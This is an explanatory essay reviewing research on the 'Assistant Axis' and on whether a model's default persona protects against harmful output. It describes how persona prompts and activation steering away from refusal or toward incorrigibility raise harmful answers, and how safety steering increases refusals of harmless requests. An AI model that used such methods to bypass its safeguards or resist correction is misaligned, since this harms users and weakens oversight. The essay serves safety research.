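1. Safety dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests, belong to the default persona.
2. Harmful behavior is therefore far from the default.
3. Behavior far from the default is hard to produce and breaks easily.
4. So distance from the default protects people from harmful behavior.

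There is fairly good evidence that refusal depends on the default persona, but weak evidence that harmful behavior is hard to reach through steering.

### Whether safety belongs to the default persona

Lu and colleagues gave their three models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a prompt assigning a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful. Without the persona prompts, the rate was 0.5% to 4.5%.

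The models' usual harmlessness therefore depends on which persona is active. But besides moving the models away from their default, these prompts described characters who would want to help with the request, such as a violent extremist. A model playing a dull or kindly character might have refused.

A milder example comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which repeated classic psychology experiments with language models. In an experiment on favoritism between groups, models given either of two personas refused much less often than models given none. The study did not test a persona that was only a name, so it can't show whether the personas' traits caused the drop or any assigned identity would have.

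Characters can keep some of the assistant's habits. When Danilov and colleagues had a model play characters, the characters still comforted the user. A character might still lose the assistant's safety dispositions, remaining kind to the user but no longer refusing dangerous requests.

Some of the assistant's harmlessness may come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the assistant end of the axis and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The steered models more often described supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, and called themselves friendly or kind. People like this rarely help with crimes, but they aren't known for letting others correct or retrain them. The experiments with the axis measured harmful answers, so they don't establish that honesty or corrigibility is also part of the default persona.

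### Harm along the Assistant Axis

To test whether harm increases with distance from the default persona, Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 conversation openings. They measured where the model's first reply fell on the Assistant Axis, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions.

Harmful answers were more common when the first reply was further from the assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the squared correlations). Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character, as with the angel and the demon. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona allows a model to take on harmful traits.

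The choice of roles could explain part of the correlation between distance and harmful answers. If many of the malicious characters are also theatrical, like demons, their style alone would place them far from the assistant. Distance would then predict harm without contributing to it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with only benevolent characters at varying distances, from a patient tutor to an angel. If the more distant ones still gave more harmful answers, distance would be a likelier cause.

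Being near the assistant end also doesn't guarantee refusal. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Practical questions, such as how a hobbyist should research investments, gradually brought its activations back to the assistant's normal range. When Qwen was then asked for help getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

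This is some evidence that harmful personas are unstable, but instability helps only when causing harm requires a long conversation, because someone who wants one dangerous answer needs the persona to last for only one reply.

### How much force harmful behavior takes

The high success rate of persona prompts counts against the idea that harmful behavior is hard to reach. Models often play villains unconvincingly, but they can still give harmful answers while doing so.

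Activation steering can also have large effects. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering raised the rate of harmful responses from at most 3% to 36% in a Qwen model, 84% in a Llama model and 94% in a Gemma model. Steering in random directions left the rate at 6% or lower, so general disruption doesn't explain the increase. Gemma responded strongly enough to make a very rare behavior common. The log odds rose by at least 6.2, more than the change needed to take the cruel king from 1% to 80% of replies.

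Harmful traits were also among the more steerable behaviors that Bas and Novak tested. Steering had some of its largest advantages over prompting on hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy. For hallucination, the trait score was over 60 points higher with steering. Bas and Novak consider this alarming because someone with access to a model's activations could make it unsafe without retraining it.

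However, safety training may have made the model ignore prompts asking for harmful traits, which would make steering look more effective by comparison. Some of the hallucination may also have come from steering damaging the model's output. Harmful traits as a group peaked lower than stock characters and faded at lower steering strengths, and in one comparison psychopathy was weaker with steering than with prompting. These results suggest harmful traits are easy to strengthen but sometimes weaken as steering gets stronger.

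### A rival to distance

Steering can make a model less safe even when the target trait has no obvious connection to harm. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as openness and sycophancy, then tested them on harmful requests. Depending on the trait and the model, the rate of harmful answers rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The largest changes came from combining steering with simple attack prompts. Steering alone usually changed the rate by less than 15 points, although in one case it raised Qwen 14B's rate from 4% to 42%.

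A trait's distance from the default persona didn't predict whether steering toward it made harmful answers more or less common. Steering toward awareness of being a language model made them more common, though assistants normally describe themselves as language models. Steering toward hostility to LGBTQ rights made them less common, though few developers would want that trait in an assistant.

A better predictor was the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the average difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests. Vectors pointing away from refusal increased harm, while those pointing toward it reduced harm. For one kind of attack prompt, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in harm in five of the six models. Judging from the p-values, each regression probably used only about nine vectors, so the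 percentages are uncertain.

The researchers then removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction. In the five larger models, this reduced the vectors' effect on harmful answers by only about 15% to 25% on average. The researchers suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers restore what was removed. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction therefore helps predict its effect on safety but explains only a small part of that effect.

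Other evidence suggests that refusal is easier to remove than to restore. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models instructed to withhold the answers to simple two-option questions. A small change to the activations released an answer, but restoring a refusal took a broader change. When the models were instead told to give the wrong answer, the change was about equally easy in both directions.

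This asymmetry could support the distance hypothesis. A model normally answers simple questions, so steering it to answer returns it to its default, while steering it to refuse moves it away. But Liu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. In that case, leaving the default was easier than returning to it, the opposite of what the protection argument predicts.

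### Steering in both directions

In their study of 31 languages, Yoo and colleagues also steered Qwen3-32B toward and away from the assistant persona while the model played an amoral character. They gave it 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages and counted only answers that gave clear, useful help. Without steering, the model gave such help in 51.1% of cases.

| Direction | Strength | Harmful help | Change in log odds | Change per unit of strength |
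|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the assistant | 0.75 | 22.9% | −1.26 | −1.68 |
| Away from the assistant | 0.50 | 57.7% | +0.27 | +0.53 |

The raw changes of 28.2 points down and 6.6 points up are not directly comparable because the steering strengths differ. But the effect per unit of strength was about three times as large toward the assistant. The overall rate of 51.1% doesn't explain this difference, because it could rise almost as far as it could fall.

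Headroom could still matter within individual languages. If the rate was already near 90% in some, steering away from the assistant couldn't raise it much there, even though the average was close to half. The scoring may also have hidden part of the effect. Lu and colleagues saw answers get worse when they steered models strongly away from the assistant, and a theatrical or confused reply is less likely to give useful help. Effects may also grow faster at higher strengths, which would favor the stronger push.

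If the difference is real, it fits the distance hypothesis. The amoral character had already moved the model away from its default, so steering toward the assistant moved it back, and the hypothesis predicts that moving back is easier than moving further away. To test this, researchers should use equal steering strengths in both directions, calculate the change in log odds for each language, and include a condition with no character.

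Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their tests with persona prompts. Steering toward the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, while steering away increased them only slightly. A plausible explanation here is that the rate of harmful answers started at 88.5%, so it could rise by at most 11.5 points.

Yoo and colleagues compared each language's own axis with the English one and found that the choice of axis mattered less than whether they steered toward or away from the assistant. When they steered away, the language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often on average than the English axis. When they steered toward the assistant, the language's own axis reduced harmful help more at every strength, but only one of these differences, 1.8 points, was statistically significant. These effects are small given how much the axes differ in direction.

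### The corrigibility asymmetry

Steering can look one-sided when a model has a strong default, as with corrigibility. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered three small open models on two-option questions. Steering had a strong effect toward incorrigibility but a smaller one toward corrigibility, which the researchers attribute to the models being highly corrigible before steering.

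Suppose a model gives the corrigible answer 95% of the time. Adding 2 to the log odds of that answer raises the rate to 99.3%, while subtracting 2 lowers it to 72%. The two shifts in log odds are equal in size, but the rate changes by 4 points in one direction and 23 in the other, only because it started close to 100%.

But Anderson and colleagues usually measured the difference between the logits of the two answers, which has no upper limit. If they saw the asymmetry on this measure too, a ceiling on the probabilities can't explain it. The model may really have responded less to steering toward a trait it already showed strongly, perhaps because its activations were already near the end of the range that affects the answer.

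Steering raised corrigibility considerably in Llama 2 13B Chat, which started at only 57%, so corrigibility doesn't seem hard to increase in general. The later models started higher and had less room to increase.

For safety, the amount of steering needed to make a model resist correction matters more than how many points its score can change. A model that starts at 95% needs a log-odds change of 2.94 to reach 50%, while one that starts at 57% needs only 0.28. A high baseline therefore offers some protection if the slopes are the same, but Anderson and colleagues show that ordinary steering can still have a strong effect.

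### Activation capping

Constantly steering a model toward the assistant could reduce harm, but Anthropic warns that it could also reduce the model's capabilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes activations only when they fall below a threshold on the Assistant Axis. It measures the activation's position on the axis, leaves it alone if it is high enough, and otherwise raises it to the threshold:

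h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, and τ is the threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the clearer name "floor" for a lower limit like this one, and "cap" for an upper limit.

In the earlier two-number example, the axis points along the first number, and the king's activation is (0.5, −3). With a threshold of 3, capping adds 2.5 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged, giving (3, −3). A consultant at (3.5, 1) is already above the threshold, so its activation stays the same. If the second number represents cruelty, capping makes the king more like an assistant without directly making him less cruel.

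Lu and colleagues chose the threshold based on the positions of 912,000 replies by the default assistant and role-played characters. The 25th percentile, which a quarter of these replies fell below, worked best. They also had to cap several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

They report that the default persona's average position was near this threshold, which is surprising for a persona at one extreme of the axis. It would mean that capping also changes many ordinary replies, though usually only slightly, so it may be too generous to say that capping affects only unusual ones.

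The paper reports that capping reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The rates in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article about the research, fit the lower figure. The rate of harmful responses fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama, reductions of 51% and 49%. By either figure, a large share of the prompts still produced harmful responses.

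Some test scores even rose slightly. Qwen's math score, for example, went from 81% to 83%, though with 1,000 problems a difference this small could be chance. The researchers also tried many combinations of layers and thresholds and seem to have chosen the best using the same tests, which could make the result look slightly better than it would on new tests.

Capping also changed long conversations in which nobody had told the model to play a harmful character. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had awakened Qwen's consciousness and said their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user a pioneer. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and encouraged healthier behavior. A few selected conversations can't show how often this works, but they suggest that capping can reduce harm from persona drift as well as from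 deliberate attacks.

### The costs of staying near the default

Steering a model toward safety can make it less useful by causing it to refuse harmless requests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that steering intended to make models safer increased these refusals by 10 to 18 percentage points. It had little effect on general knowledge or math but lowered performance on coding and tool use in some versions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together as steering strength increased. The two rates were easier to separate at moderate strengths, so developers may do better with weaker steering.

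Steering a model toward its default persona is different from steering it toward refusal. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant, refusals rose only slightly in some models, and the models usually redirected the request instead. For instance, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama suggested a boycott. The four capability tests would have detected widespread refusals, but they contained few of the borderline requests that models are most likely to refuse by mistake.

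These tests also did not measure role-play. Anthropic reports that steering toward the assistant made models more resistant to role-play prompts, which could interfere with harmless uses such as the simulated pupil who gets sums wrong. With capping, Qwen still played the information broker but gave more ethical advice. That is good for safety, but a novelist might want the broker to stay dishonest.

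Training can involve a similar tradeoff. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) studied reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. This training made models' performance more consistent across 16 personas but could also make them less faithful to the character, including when they played a kindergartener, who wouldn't believably solve every math problem correctly.

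Steering can also affect traits that seem unrelated to safety. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested pairs of behaviors in three models and found that steering one behavior significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of pairs. Many of these side effects involved a tradeoff between detailed and brief answers. Steering a model to be safer could therefore also make its explanations too short or too long.

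A threshold chosen using one language can also be wrong for many users of other languages. Yoo and colleagues compared the default persona in 31 languages with a threshold based on English. Only the English default was above it, so capping would change the model's ordinary activations in all 30 other languages. The changes would generally be largest in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not test how capping would affect the answers, but assuming that the English norm is also best in other languages, such as Swahili, would be risky.

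The default persona may also have flaws. Anthropic warns that it could inherit unhelpful associations from its training data or lack the judgment that difficult situations require. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) similarly notes that methods for keeping simulated people stable can preserve an inaccurate persona as easily as an accurate one. If a model flatters people by default, capping could keep it flattering them. The developer would have to train the model to be more candid, then remeasure the axis and choose a new threshold, because the old ones would describe the flattering assistant.
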